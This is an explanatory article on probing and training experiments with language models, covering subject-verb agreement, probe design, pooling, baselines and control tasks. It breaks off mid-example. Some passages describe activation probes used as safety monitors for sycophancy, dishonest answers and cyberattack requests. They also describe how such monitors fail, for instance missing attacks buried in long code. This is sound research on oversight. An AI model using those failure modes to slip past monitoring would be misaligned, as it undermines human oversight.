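# Probing and Training Experiments on Language Models: Methods, Findings and Access to Model Internals

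## The inside of a language model and two ways to experiment on it

Researchers use probing and training experiments to study how a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, arrives at its output. A language model takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Its designers choose the layout of the computation and the goal of training. An automatic procedure then sets the millions or billions of numbers on which the output depends, and nobody writes down what any of them is for. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe this as the black-box problem of machine learning. Researchers approach the problem either by recording or altering what a finished model computes while it processes a text, or by training models differently and comparing the results.

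In "The keys to the cabinet are", the verb has to agree with "keys", but the nearest noun is the singular "cabinet". Linguists call such a misleading noun an attractor. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) describes an experiment, published by the psychologists Bock and Miller in 1991, in which speakers who heard "the key to the cabinets" often continued with "are". Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016) turned this phenomenon into a test for neural networks in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, and researchers still use it.

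### From words to scores

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Keller and Eisenmann's example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness". "The keys to the cabinet" becomes five tokens, one per word. The model then looks up each token's embedding, which is a list of numbers. In Pythia-1b, a small model built for research, each embedding has 2,048 numbers.

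These lists then pass through a stack of layers, sixteen of them in Pythia-1b. A layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately. Both parts read a token's list, compute something from it and add the result back in, so that for every token

list after the layer = list before the layer + attention output + feed-forward output.

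In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own, and a layer passes information to later layers by adding to it. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

The attention part of each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, eight in Pythia-1b. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, combines what it reads from their residual streams in those proportions, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Information therefore flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the stream at "keys" can't contain anything about the later token "cabinet". The model predicts the verb from the stream at "cabinet", the fifth and last token. Whatever distinguishes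 "keys" from "key" must therefore get there from the second token, and only attention can move it.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the stream at "cabinet" into one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. If z stands for a logit and p for a probability, it follows that

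log p(are) − log p(is) = z(are) − z(is),

so the difference between two logits measures how strongly the model favours one verb over the other. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, measured this gap in Pythia-1b on 192 pairs of sentences of the cabinet type. It averaged 3.48 in favour of the correct verb, which corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1.

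An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at a given layer and token. For the five tokens of the example, the residual stream after each of the sixteen layers alone contains 163,840 numbers in total. Anyone who runs the model on their own machine can save them all.

### How training sets the weights

Activations change with every text, but the weights stay the same once training is over. The weights are the entries of the matrices that layers use to read and write, and Pythia-1b has about a billion of them.

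The weights start at random values, and pretraining adjusts them. The model receives a stretch of text from a very large collection and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong guess produces a large loss. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then goes on to the next batch of text. Pythia-1b went through 143,000 such steps, with no explicit rules about subjects, verbs or plurals.

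Fine-tuning continues the training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, favour answers that human raters liked, or write out intermediate reasoning before it answers. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training. The random seed is the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights. The Pythia models are useful for studying how a model changes during training and how much the seed matters, because their makers released many checkpoints and, for each of the smaller sizes, versions trained with ten different seeds.

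Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, though many such releases contain only the final checkpoint. Users reach a closed model through its developer's service, which mostly returns text. Outsiders may not know even basic facts about a closed model's architecture. For example, Millière noted in *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) that the number of attention heads in OpenAI's GPT-4 was not public. Most of the experiments described below require open weights or a developer's cooperation.

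### Fixed weights or changed training

Experiments on a fixed model do not change its weights. In some, the researcher only reads the model's activations, most often with a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict some property from them, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. In others, the researcher intervenes by changing activations during a run and observing what happens to the output.

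Training experiments vary the data, the objective, the size or the seed, and compare the resulting models. Linzen and colleagues ran an early one on subject-verb agreement using LSTMs, an older type of network that takes in a text word by word and carries a summary forward. One network, trained on Wikipedia sentences to label the coming verb as singular or plural, erred in 0.83 per cent of cases. Millière reports an error rate of 6.78 per cent for another, which was trained only to predict the next word. On sentences with several attractors, the next-word network did worse than chance. Linzen and colleagues concluded that predicting the next word is too weak a signal for learning agreement. That conclusion has not held up beyond LSTMs. Millière cites later tests by Goldberg in which even a small transformer came close to perfect on the same task without any grammatical labels. A training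 comparison measures the effect of the factor it varies, given everything it holds fixed, and here the architecture mattered a great deal. The next-word result also came from a single training run.

Many studies combine the two approaches. Yao and colleagues read and altered activations at successive training checkpoints of Pythia-1b and of ten seeds of a smaller Pythia model.

### Four questions

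Researchers use these experiments to investigate what information the activations contain, whether the model uses it, when and why it arose during training, and whether it can give warning of bad behaviour.

A language model's answers don't settle what it represents and uses, because it can get them right in different ways. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" may have registered a plural subject, or it may have relied on a shortcut. Linzen and colleagues trained a network that saw only the nouns of each sentence, in order, and it still got about 95 per cent of Wikipedia cases right, since most sentences are short and contain no attractor. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, followed small Pythia models through training and found that they used one shortcut after another. At first the models almost always rated "is" above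 "are", the rarer word, and so scored well on singular subjects without using grammar. Somewhere between steps 128 and 512, they began to match the verb to the noun just before it. Accuracy rose on phrases like "The keys to the cabinets" and fell on phrases like "The key to the cabinets". It improved on all the phrase types only later.

The cabinet sentence is a good test item because both shortcuts lead to "is". If the model answers "are", it could still be following another rule, such as "agree with the first noun", which would fail on "The toys that the boy", where the next verb belongs to "boy". More test sentences can eliminate more rules. If replacing "keys" with "key" flips the verb, then some information about that noun certainly reaches the output. But behaviour alone cannot show what form that information takes, including whether the model represents the subject's number as such,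 or which components carry it. A wrong answer also leaves the cause unclear, because the plural may be present in the stream at "keys" and never reach "cabinet", or it may arrive but be too weak to outweigh the influence of the nearer noun.

Yao and colleagues give the clearest case of a model's internal mechanism changing while its answers stayed mostly correct. Pythia-1b scored 99.0 per cent on their sentences at step 2,000 and 94.8 per cent at the end of training. Early on, two attention heads in the last layer carried the subject's number to the verb position. By step 18,000, a head two layers further down had become the most important, and it remained so. The model also needed fewer feed-forward units at the subject. A behavioural test at those checkpoints would have shown a competent model each time, with a slight decline in accuracy. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant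 Algorithmic Cores*, also shows that models can perform similarly but differ internally. Three tiny transformers trained from different seeds on one simple prediction task all came near the best possible accuracy, with weights that bore almost no resemblance to each other.

Examining a network's internals can show that it contains particular information. When Linzen and colleagues examined the word vectors of their number-labelling network, the direction along which the vectors varied most matched almost perfectly whether a noun was singular or plural. The network had no access to the ending "-s", because it treated each word as an arbitrary symbol, and it had never received labels for nouns.

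However, a model does not necessarily use the information that a probe finds in its activations. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) includes a pilot with a two-layer transformer trained on artificial agreement sentences. Probes could predict features of the sentences' hierarchical structure from the model's activations, but the model did not need those features for its answers. In three of the training runs, it needed a single attention link from the verb position back to the subject, and its accuracy collapsed when the experimenters blocked that link.

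To show that a model uses information in its activations, a researcher has to intervene on them. Yao and colleagues took pairs of sentences that differ only in "key" or "keys", and copied the values of eighteen feed-forward units and one attention head from a run on one sentence into a run on the other. This moved the model's verb preference 83 per cent of the way to its preference on the other sentence. They do not claim to have found the whole mechanism, since a second head and some units at the preposition also carry part of the signal. In each of six larger models, from GPT-2 to a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, Schiffman found a single direction in the activations that governs whether the model chooses a singular or plural verb. Removing this direction made agreement worse, and flipping it made the models write plural verbs for singular subjects and singular verbs for plural ones.

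Checkpoints help show when a model learns agreement. In the Pythia models that Yao and colleagues studied, agreement was in place by step 2,000, within the first 2 per cent of training. It is harder to establish why it arose. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that the models learn the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of longer sequences, which would explain the order in which the shortcuts appear. They present this explanation as exploratory. A direct test would be to train a model on text in which "are" outnumbers "is" and see whether the early preference reverses.

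Probing also has a more practical aim than studying grammar, which is to warn of bad behaviour. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) concerns the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. The experimenters recorded activations in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct just before it began its reply, and used them to predict whether it would agree with the user on topics held out from training. At layer 8 the AUROC was 0.81, meaning that a random case of agreement had an 81% chance of scoring higher than a random case of disagreement. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect prediction 1.0. The result is moderate, and agreement is not in itself a fault, because the user may be right. At layer 24 the AUROC was still 0.72, but altering the activations there had almost no effect on the reply. The activations may still be useful for a warning even if they don't cause the agreement.

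### Where probing came from

In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to two papers from 2015, one by Köhn and one by Gupta and colleagues. Both groups trained classifiers to predict grammatical and semantic properties from an older kind of word embedding, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. They wanted to evaluate embeddings in more detail than they could by plugging them into a larger system and checking whether it improved. A year later, Shi, Padhi and Knight trained classifiers on the internal states of a translation network to find out how much syntax it had learned without being explicitly trained on it.

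In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) trained linear classifiers, which they called probes, on the intermediate layers of image classifiers. They compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In the image model ResNet-50, a probe on the raw input got 99 per cent of images wrong, one after the first block of layers 94 per cent, and one after the last block 31 per cent. Alain and Bengio point out that a later layer cannot contain more information about the image than the layer before it. The error falls because the information becomes easier for a simple classifier to extract. They also found that the random layers of an untrained digit-recognition network, a small one, cut the probe's error from 8 to 2 per cent, so a probe can do well even when the network has learned nothing.

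Neuroscientists had been using a similar method for years. A brain scanner measures a signal related to blood oxygen in thousands of small volumes called voxels, and earlier analyses looked at whether activity in a region rose or fell. Multi-voxel pattern analysis, which *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) discusses alongside probes, uses the pattern across many voxels to work out what information the activity contains, such as which task a person is doing. *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses* (2016) illustrates how two measurements that each overlap heavily between conditions can distinguish those conditions when combined. As with a probe, researchers test the classifier on recordings that were not used to train it. Experiments on a language model are easier because the recordings are complete and free of measurement noise, and the experimenter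 can change any number in them and run the same sentence again.

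## How a probe is built

In Belinkov's definition, a probing experiment begins with a trained model f, which maps an input x to an output and computes activations f_l(x) at each layer l along the way. A probe g is a separate, much smaller function that maps f_l(x) to a property z. The researcher trains and tests g on a probing dataset, which pairs each input x with the correct value of z. In the cabinet example, f is Pythia-1b. If x is "The keys to the cabinet", f_l(x) could be the residual stream at "cabinet" after layer l, and z could be 1 for a plural subject and 0 for a singular one.

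Training changes only the probe, g, while the weights of the model, f, stay frozen. Belinkov points out that the result depends on the probe, the model and the data used to train each, so a high score can't be attributed to the model alone.

### From a property to a score

The researcher first has to decide what to look for. Belinkov counts this as a limitation, because a probe can only find properties that someone has thought to label. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for "high-stakes" conversations, meaning conversations with a chatbot that could lead to significant harm in the real world.

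The next step is to collect examples that differ in the chosen property and as little as possible in anything else, since a probe will use any difference that separates the classes. When McKenzie and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to write high- and low-stakes messages, the results relied too much on particular words. They then had it invent situations first and write messages for each one in different tones, lengths and languages. They also had GPT-4o rate the stakes of every message from 1 to 10, and discarded those rated 4 to 7 as ambiguous. In *PoolBench*, Agarwal (2026) controlled the examples more tightly for properties that depend on specific words, such as hedging. He used a set of rules to rewrite each passage without the hedges, so the positive and negative versions shared a topic and had almost the same length.

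The researcher also has to choose a layer and a token. Many researchers use the last token, because information from the whole text can reach it. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) did so on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* Like most researchers, they found the best layer by trial, which was layer 20 in Google's Gemma-2-9B. McKenzie and colleagues chose layer 31 of the 80 in Meta's Llama-3.3-70B by cross-validation. They split the training data into five parts, trained on four, tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. Accuracy rose until about layer 30 and then slowly declined.

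The researcher then runs the model on every example, saves the activations and trains the probe on some of them. The researcher should use validation data to choose settings such as the layer, and compute the final score on test data not used for training or for that choice. Otherwise the score tends to be too high, because the layer that scores best among many often does so partly by chance.

Accuracy is the share of test examples that the probe classifies correctly, and it depends on the threshold above which a score counts as positive. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, but a high AUROC doesn't guarantee good results at a strict threshold. McKenzie and colleagues' probes for high-stakes conversations had an average AUROC of more than 0.91 on conversations quite unlike the training data. But when the threshold was set to flag only 1 per cent of low-stakes conversations, the best probe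 caught 43 per cent of the high-stakes ones.

### The main types of probe

The simplest probe is the difference of means. If μ₊ is the average activation of the positive examples and μ₋ that of the negative ones, then

w = μ₊ − μ₋, and the score of an activation a is w · a = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + …

Suppose each activation has only two numbers. The positive examples are (2, 1) and (3, 2), with an average of (2.5, 1.5). The negative examples are (0, 1) and (1, 0), with an average of (0.5, 0.5). Subtracting the negative average from the positive one gives w = (2, 1), so the score is twice the first number plus the second. The midpoint between the two averages, (1.5, 1), scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 = 4, which is a natural threshold. The positive examples score 5 and 8, and the negative ones 1 and 2. A new activation, (2, 0.5), scores 4.5, so the probe classifies it as positive. On a graph, the points that score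 4 form a straight line, and every point on the positive side is closer to the positive average than to the negative one.

The difference of means uses only the two averages. Logistic regression instead adjusts w and a constant b to fit the individual labels. It turns the score into a probability,

p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)),

and training minimises the average of −log(probability given to the correct label). With w = (2, 1) and b = −4, the new activation has a probability of σ(0.5), or 0.62, of being positive. Doubling w and b leaves the dividing line where it was but raises this probability to 0.73. Since all four training examples are already on the correct side, larger weights always reduce the loss, and w would grow without limit. The same thing tends to happen with real activations, which have thousands of coordinates and often fewer examples than that. Researchers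 therefore usually add a penalty on the size of w.

Both of these are linear probes, and they read a single direction in activation space. If the positive examples were (0, 0) and (1, 1) and the negative ones (0, 1) and (1, 0), no straight line could separate them. A small neural network could, using

score = v · ReLU(Ma + c),

where M is a matrix, c and v are lists of numbers, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training sets all three. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) includes a network of this kind, with 256 hidden units, alongside logistic regression to check how much a linear probe leaves unread. The extra flexibility also makes it easier for a probe to memorise its training examples, which researchers can check with control tasks.

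An attention probe takes in the activations a₁, …, a_S of all S tokens of a text and learns how much weight to give each one:

score = Σ_s α_s (v · a_s), where α_s = exp(q · a_s) / Σ_t exp(q · a_t).

The list v has the same role as w in a linear probe, and q determines the weights α_s, which add up to one. McKenzie and colleagues show how both affect the classification. In a message about laundering money, the words "money" and "launder" had high values and high weights, and the probe classified the message as high-stakes. In another message, "jammer" had a high value, but "research" and "purposes" had most of the weight, and the probe classified the message as low-stakes.

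### Pooling over a long text

Other probes need a fixed rule, called pooling, for turning many tokens into one score. Last-token pooling uses only the last token's score, w · a_S. Mean pooling averages w · a_s over all tokens, and max pooling takes the highest value.

Mean pooling can lose a brief signal. Suppose ten tokens of a harmful request score 5 each and the rest of the text scores −1 per token. In a text of 20 tokens the mean is 2, but in a text of 10,000 tokens it is −0.994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, observed this with probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts of up to about a million tokens, with attacks placed before, after or in the middle of large amounts of code.

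| Probe | Short attacks missed | Attacks in long texts missed | Harmless long texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean pooling | 13.69% | 99.13% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.0% |
| Attention in training, maximum in use | 8.35% | 0.0% | 43.97% |
| Attention within ten-token windows, highest window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 1.23% |
| Attention, trained on long texts too | 9.40% | 1.34% | 1.17% |

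The ordinary attention probe also failed on long texts, because a very large number of small weights can outweigh a few large ones. Taking the highest token score caught every attack but flagged almost half of the harmless texts, because a text of a million tokens is likely to contain a few that score high by chance. Averaging scores over short windows before taking the maximum reduces the effect of single tokens without hiding a short request. Training on long texts worked about as well but took 22 times as much compute.

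Max pooling, which scores every token and keeps the maximum, isn't better in general. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (2026), applying it to directions fitted at the last token lowered AUROC in all six cases, by up to 0.10. This tested the directions on tokens they weren't fitted on, so it doesn't show that a direction fitted on all tokens would do worse. McKenzie and colleagues got their best results from pooling rules that take every token into account, probably because what makes a conversation high-stakes is often spread across it. Their last-token probe did consistently badly. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), however, the last token worked best for detecting environmental topics, and the maximum for social and governance topics.

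Agarwal compared 19 pooling rules on 17 properties and three models, using passages mostly 300 to 500 tokens long. The best rule had an average AUROC of 0.780, against 0.764 for the last token. The average understates the difference because every rule did well on some properties and close to chance on others. On properties of medium difficulty, the best rule beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113. The right rule depends on how long the texts are and whether the signal is brief or spread out, and researchers can test their choice on validation data that resemble the intended use.

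### How many examples a probe needs

Anyone who wants to detect a rare kind of misbehaviour may have thousands of ordinary, or negative, examples and very few positive ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether it is better to train a probe on all the negative examples or only on as many as there are positives. One task was to detect spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B. The other was to detect dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to questions it answered correctly when the prompt did not push it towards a false answer. The unbalanced training sets contained 1,750 negative examples for spam and 340 for honesty.

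They compared 13 probes from four families: linear probes, attention probes, probes that compare the angle between an activation and each class average, and linear probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. For the linear probes, they gave positive examples more weight in the loss, because otherwise a probe could do well by labeling everything negative. They repeated the training with ten random shuffles of the data and tested on equal numbers of positive and negative examples.

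With 1 to 10 positive examples, the additional negative examples raised the AUROC of the five best probes by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. At a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, these probes caught 9.3 percentage points more of the spam and 3.4 points more of the dishonest answers. With 50 to 150 positives, the gain in AUROC was zero on spam and 0.007 on honesty. The benefit did not clearly extend to spam in text messages, where AUROC rose by 0.012 with 1 to 10 positives but the share of spam caught at the same false-alarm rate fell by 3.1 points.

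Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write more spam based on the few real examples. Doubling the number of positives this way raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.026, roughly as much as doubling the number of real ones. Using ten or twenty times as many made results worse, apparently because the probes began to detect the style of the synthetic emails. Among Qwen models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, probes on larger models tended to need fewer positives, though not every increase in model size reduced the number needed.

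These results suggest that a handful of positives can be enough to train a usable probe, at least for spam, which Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge is an easy concept for current models. The averages also cover only the five best probes, and a researcher with three positives would have none left over to identify the best ones. McKenzie and colleagues found that mean pooling was strongest on small training sets, while attention probes needed more data to reach their best performance. They also improved a probe trained on synthetic data by adding just 32 labelled examples from the setting where they meant to use it.

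### Text classifiers, fine-tuning and the logit lens

A probe that picks out sentences with plural subjects shows that a particular model's activations, at a particular layer and token, contain information about the subject's number. A classifier that reads the text can solve the same task, but its success shows only that the words reveal the number.

Fine-tuning, unlike probing, changes the model itself. For comparison with their probes, McKenzie and colleagues replaced the output layer of several Llama and Gemma models with a linear classifier and trained all the weights on the high-stakes task. A model trained this way may learn to compute something it did not compute before, so its success is weak evidence of what the original model computed. The probes on Llama-3.3-70B performed about as well as fine-tuned or prompted models with 8 to 12 billion weights, but the largest prompted models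 did better. If the chatbot has already computed the activations while replying, an attention probe needs around 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 16 billion for a separate model with 8 billion weights.

The logit lens needs no labels and no training. It applies the model's own final step, a rescaling followed by the output matrix W_U, to the stream h_l after an earlier layer:

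logits at layer l = W_U · Norm(h_l).

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) explain in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that this amounts to zeroing everything that the later layers would add. Applied at "cabinet" halfway through Pythia-1b, the method would give scores for "are" and "is". If "are" scored higher, the stream would already favour the plural verb in a form that the output layer can use. If not, the stream might still encode the subject's number in another form, which a probe might find.

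The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the lens in 2020 and found that in GPT-2 the predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one from layer to layer. It works less well on some other models. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of the layers the top prediction was often just the input token. Earlier layers may store information in a different format from the last one, and the output matrix fits only the last. Their tuned lens corrects for this by replacing h_l with A_l h_l + b_l. Training sets the matrix A_l and the list b_l for each layer so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. *MicroLens* (2026) describes a newer version, the J-lens, which uses web text to estimate the average effect of changes at a given layer on the top of the network. All three lenses give their results as scores for tokens in the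 vocabulary. That suits a choice between "is" and "are", but a property such as whether a conversation is high-stakes may not show up in any prediction of the next word.

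## What a high probe score does and does not show

Suppose a probe on Pythia-1b's activations correctly predicts whether the subject is plural in 95 per cent of new sentences. Researchers could draw three conclusions. The activations may merely contain this information. They may contain it in a form that is easy to extract, so later layers could readily use it. Or the probe may have learned to identify plural subjects itself, from activations that do little more than record which words are in the sentence. Belinkov notes that papers describe what probes measure with words such as "readability" and "usability", often without defining them.

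### Baselines

A probe's score means little without something to compare it with. If 90 per cent of the test sentences have singular subjects, a probe that always predicts "singular" is right 90 per cent of the time. Researchers call this accuracy the majority-class baseline. Belinkov also recommends comparing the score with an upper bound, such as human accuracy or the accuracy of a model trained to predict the property directly from the text.

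A random-weight baseline is more demanding. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on an untrained network with the same design. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, did this with ELMo, a 2018 language model that has two LSTM layers on top of a vector for each word. They trained linear probes to predict each word's part of speech from 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. The probe was right on 97.2 per cent of words at ELMo's first layer and 96.6 per cent at its second. When an untrained LSTM network replaced the two layers, a probe trained on its output was still right on 96.3 per cent.

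So almost none of the 97 per cent depends on what the two layers had learned. The baseline kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and most English words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word will usually be right. The gap was wider when the task was to find the word that each word grammatically depends on, which relies more on context. A simple probe scored 80 per cent on the untrained network and 90 per cent on ELMo's first layer. The amount of data used to train the probe also matters. Hewitt and Liang cite earlier work by Zhang and Bowman, in which trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones on parts of speech only when the probe had fewer training examples.

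### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang wanted to know how much of a probe's score could come from memorising words. They designed a control task in which every word in the vocabulary has a random part-of-speech tag and keeps it wherever it appears. "Keys" might always be an adverb and "cabinet" always a preposition. Knowing English doesn't help with this task. The probe has to work out from the activation which word it has been given, and remember that word's tag from training. They then defined

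selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

These are their results for parts of speech at ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units was only 0.1 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on the real tags, but it learned the random tags almost as well as the real ones. Its 97.3 per cent accuracy is therefore weak evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units made the probe much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and was then the most popular way to limit probes, did not reliably help.

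Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 versus 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which is closer to the word vectors, and that the probe uses it. On the untrained network, the probe's selectivity was only 20.6. The probe was barely more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network, but it apparently relied less on word identity in the second layer.

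This explanation shows that control accuracy depends on the activations as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses this point to object to judging probes by selectivity. Its different kind of probe scored about 94 per cent on real parts of speech and 74 per cent on random ones. This was the lowest selectivity of the probes compared, although other experiments in the paper suggested that this probe was the least prone to learning the task by itself. If the probe alone were responsible for the 74 per cent, it should do equally well on any activations, including those of an untrained model.

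Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, even though memorising words is a large part of knowing a language. They also point out that the control task, unlike real grammar, gives a word the same tag in every sentence, so a lookup table is the ideal solution. In real grammar, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence.

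The most selective probe can also miss information. On the task of finding the word that each word depends on, Hewitt and Liang's simple probe had an accuracy of 89.0 per cent and a selectivity of 6.6. A probe with one hidden layer was more accurate, at 92.3 per cent, but did even better on the control task, so its selectivity was −0.7. Hewitt and Liang accept that the more complex probe may be preferable in such cases. Selectivity is more useful for interpreting a score than for choosing a probe.

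Belinkov notes that it is also hard to apply to properties of whole texts. A word given a random tag in training will appear again in the test data, but a whole conversation almost never will, so memorising a conversation's tag would not help the probe in testing.

### Control datasets

Even if the probe did not learn the task by itself, the model may have learned to encode the property without needing it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested this with natural language inference, a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained models on 69,652 sentence pairs from a standard dataset, selecting only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense couldn't help a model choose between the three answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on an equal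 number of pairs with mixed tenses.

They then froze the models and trained probes to predict the tense of other sentences, half of them in the past tense. They used different tense-signalling words in the probe's training and test data, so that it could not succeed by memorising them. For one of the LSTM models, the probe was right on 82.8 per cent of sentences after past-tense training and 82.9 per cent after mixed training. Results were similar for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object.

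Much of this information came from the models' initial word vectors, which another system had learned from a large amount of text. When the same type of model started from random word vectors and trained on the whole dataset, the tense probe's accuracy fell from 82.5 to 61.4 per cent. But even with random starting vectors, training only on the past tense made little difference to the probe's accuracy, which was 63.1 per cent after past-tense training and 63.8 per cent after mixed training.

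The past-tense data probably included some verbs in other tenses, because the automatic method for identifying tense agreed with the labels of an existing probing dataset only 89 per cent of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, "a" or "b". They inserted a "c" later in half of the strings, chosen at random, so it had nothing to do with the answer. A probe could still detect the "c" with accuracy well above chance. It did worse on smaller networks, which suggests that a network with little capacity is more likely to lose information irrelevant to its task.

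The experiments used LSTMs and models that add up word vectors, so the exact figures may not apply to transformers. But the experiments show that decoding a property from a model does not prove that the model's task required it. Only an intervention can show whether the model uses the property.

### The argument that every property is encoded

Pimentel and colleagues also challenged the assumption that a good probe has to be simple. They define probing for a property T in activations R as estimating the mutual information between the two:

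I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R).

The entropy H(T) is the average number of bits needed to specify the property. H(T | R) is the average number still needed by someone who knows the activations. If half of all sentences have plural subjects, H(T) is 1 bit. If the activations fully determine whether the subject is plural, H(T | R) is 0 and the mutual information is also 1 bit.

Nobody can calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's average loss in bits, −log₂(probability given to the correct label), sets an upper limit on it. A probe that gives every correct label a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.15 bits, so the activations must contain at least 0.85 bits of information about the subject's number. A better probe that gives a probability of 0.99 raises this minimum to 0.99 bits. Apart from errors due to a limited test set, a probe can only underestimate the mutual information, so the probe with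 the lowest loss gives the best estimate, however complex it is. On this view, there is no difference between a probe that finds the information and one that learns the task.

The next premise is the data-processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source. A language model computes its activations R from the sentence S alone, so they can't contain more information about the subject's number T than the sentence does: I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S).

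Pimentel and colleagues then argue that the model doesn't lose any information either. They assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same activations. An exact match would be very unlikely because activations can vary continuously, while the set of possible sentences is countable and so much smaller. Under this assumption, someone with unlimited computing power could recover the sentence from its activations and then determine the property from the text.

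It follows that I(T; R) = I(T; S), so the activations contain exactly as much information about the subject's number as the sentence itself. The same is true of every property that the text determines, so the answer to "is it encoded?" is trivially yes. The argument doesn't depend on what the model has learned, so it also applies to a network with random weights.

Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption that activations are unique ignores rounding in computer arithmetic, but this is a minor weakness. The definition of probing is easier to dispute, because mutual information doesn't measure how hard information is to extract, which is what most researchers who train a linear probe care about.

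They compared how much information about a word's part of speech probes could extract from BERT, an early transformer that takes the whole sentence into account, and from fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. For each estimate they trained 50 probes and kept the best. In English, specifying a word's part of speech takes 3.61 bits on average. The fastText vectors left 0.39 bits of uncertainty and BERT's activations left 0.23, so BERT provided 0.16 bits more. They argue that BERT can never provide less information than fastText. Yet in six of the eleven languages, the estimate for BERT was no higher than for fastText, and in Turkish it was 0.13 bits lower. They attribute this to limited training data, which left the probes short of the theoretical optimum. So even their best probes measured how easily a probe could learn to extract part of speech. They recommend that future work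 define ease of extraction more rigorously.

### Two ways to measure ease of extraction

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures the amount of data or the probe complexity needed to reach a good score. A hypothetical sender who knows the activations and the labels must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who knows only the activations. If a simple rule connects the activations to the labels, both can discover it early and use fewer bits for the remaining labels.

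In the online version, the sender transmits the first block of labels without a probe. The sender and receiver then train the same probe on that block and use it to encode the next one. Each label encoded this way takes −log₂(p) bits, where p is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. After each block, the two sides retrain the probe on everything sent so far, until the receiver has all the labels.

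Suppose we probe two models, A and B, for whether a sentence's subject is plural, using 100 sentences, half of which have plural subjects. Each of the first ten labels takes 1 bit to encode. On model A's activations, a probe trained on ten labels gives each correct label a probability of 0.8, and one trained on 40 gives it 0.95. On model B's activations, the probe trained on ten labels does no better than chance, at 0.5, and the one trained on 40 reaches 0.8.

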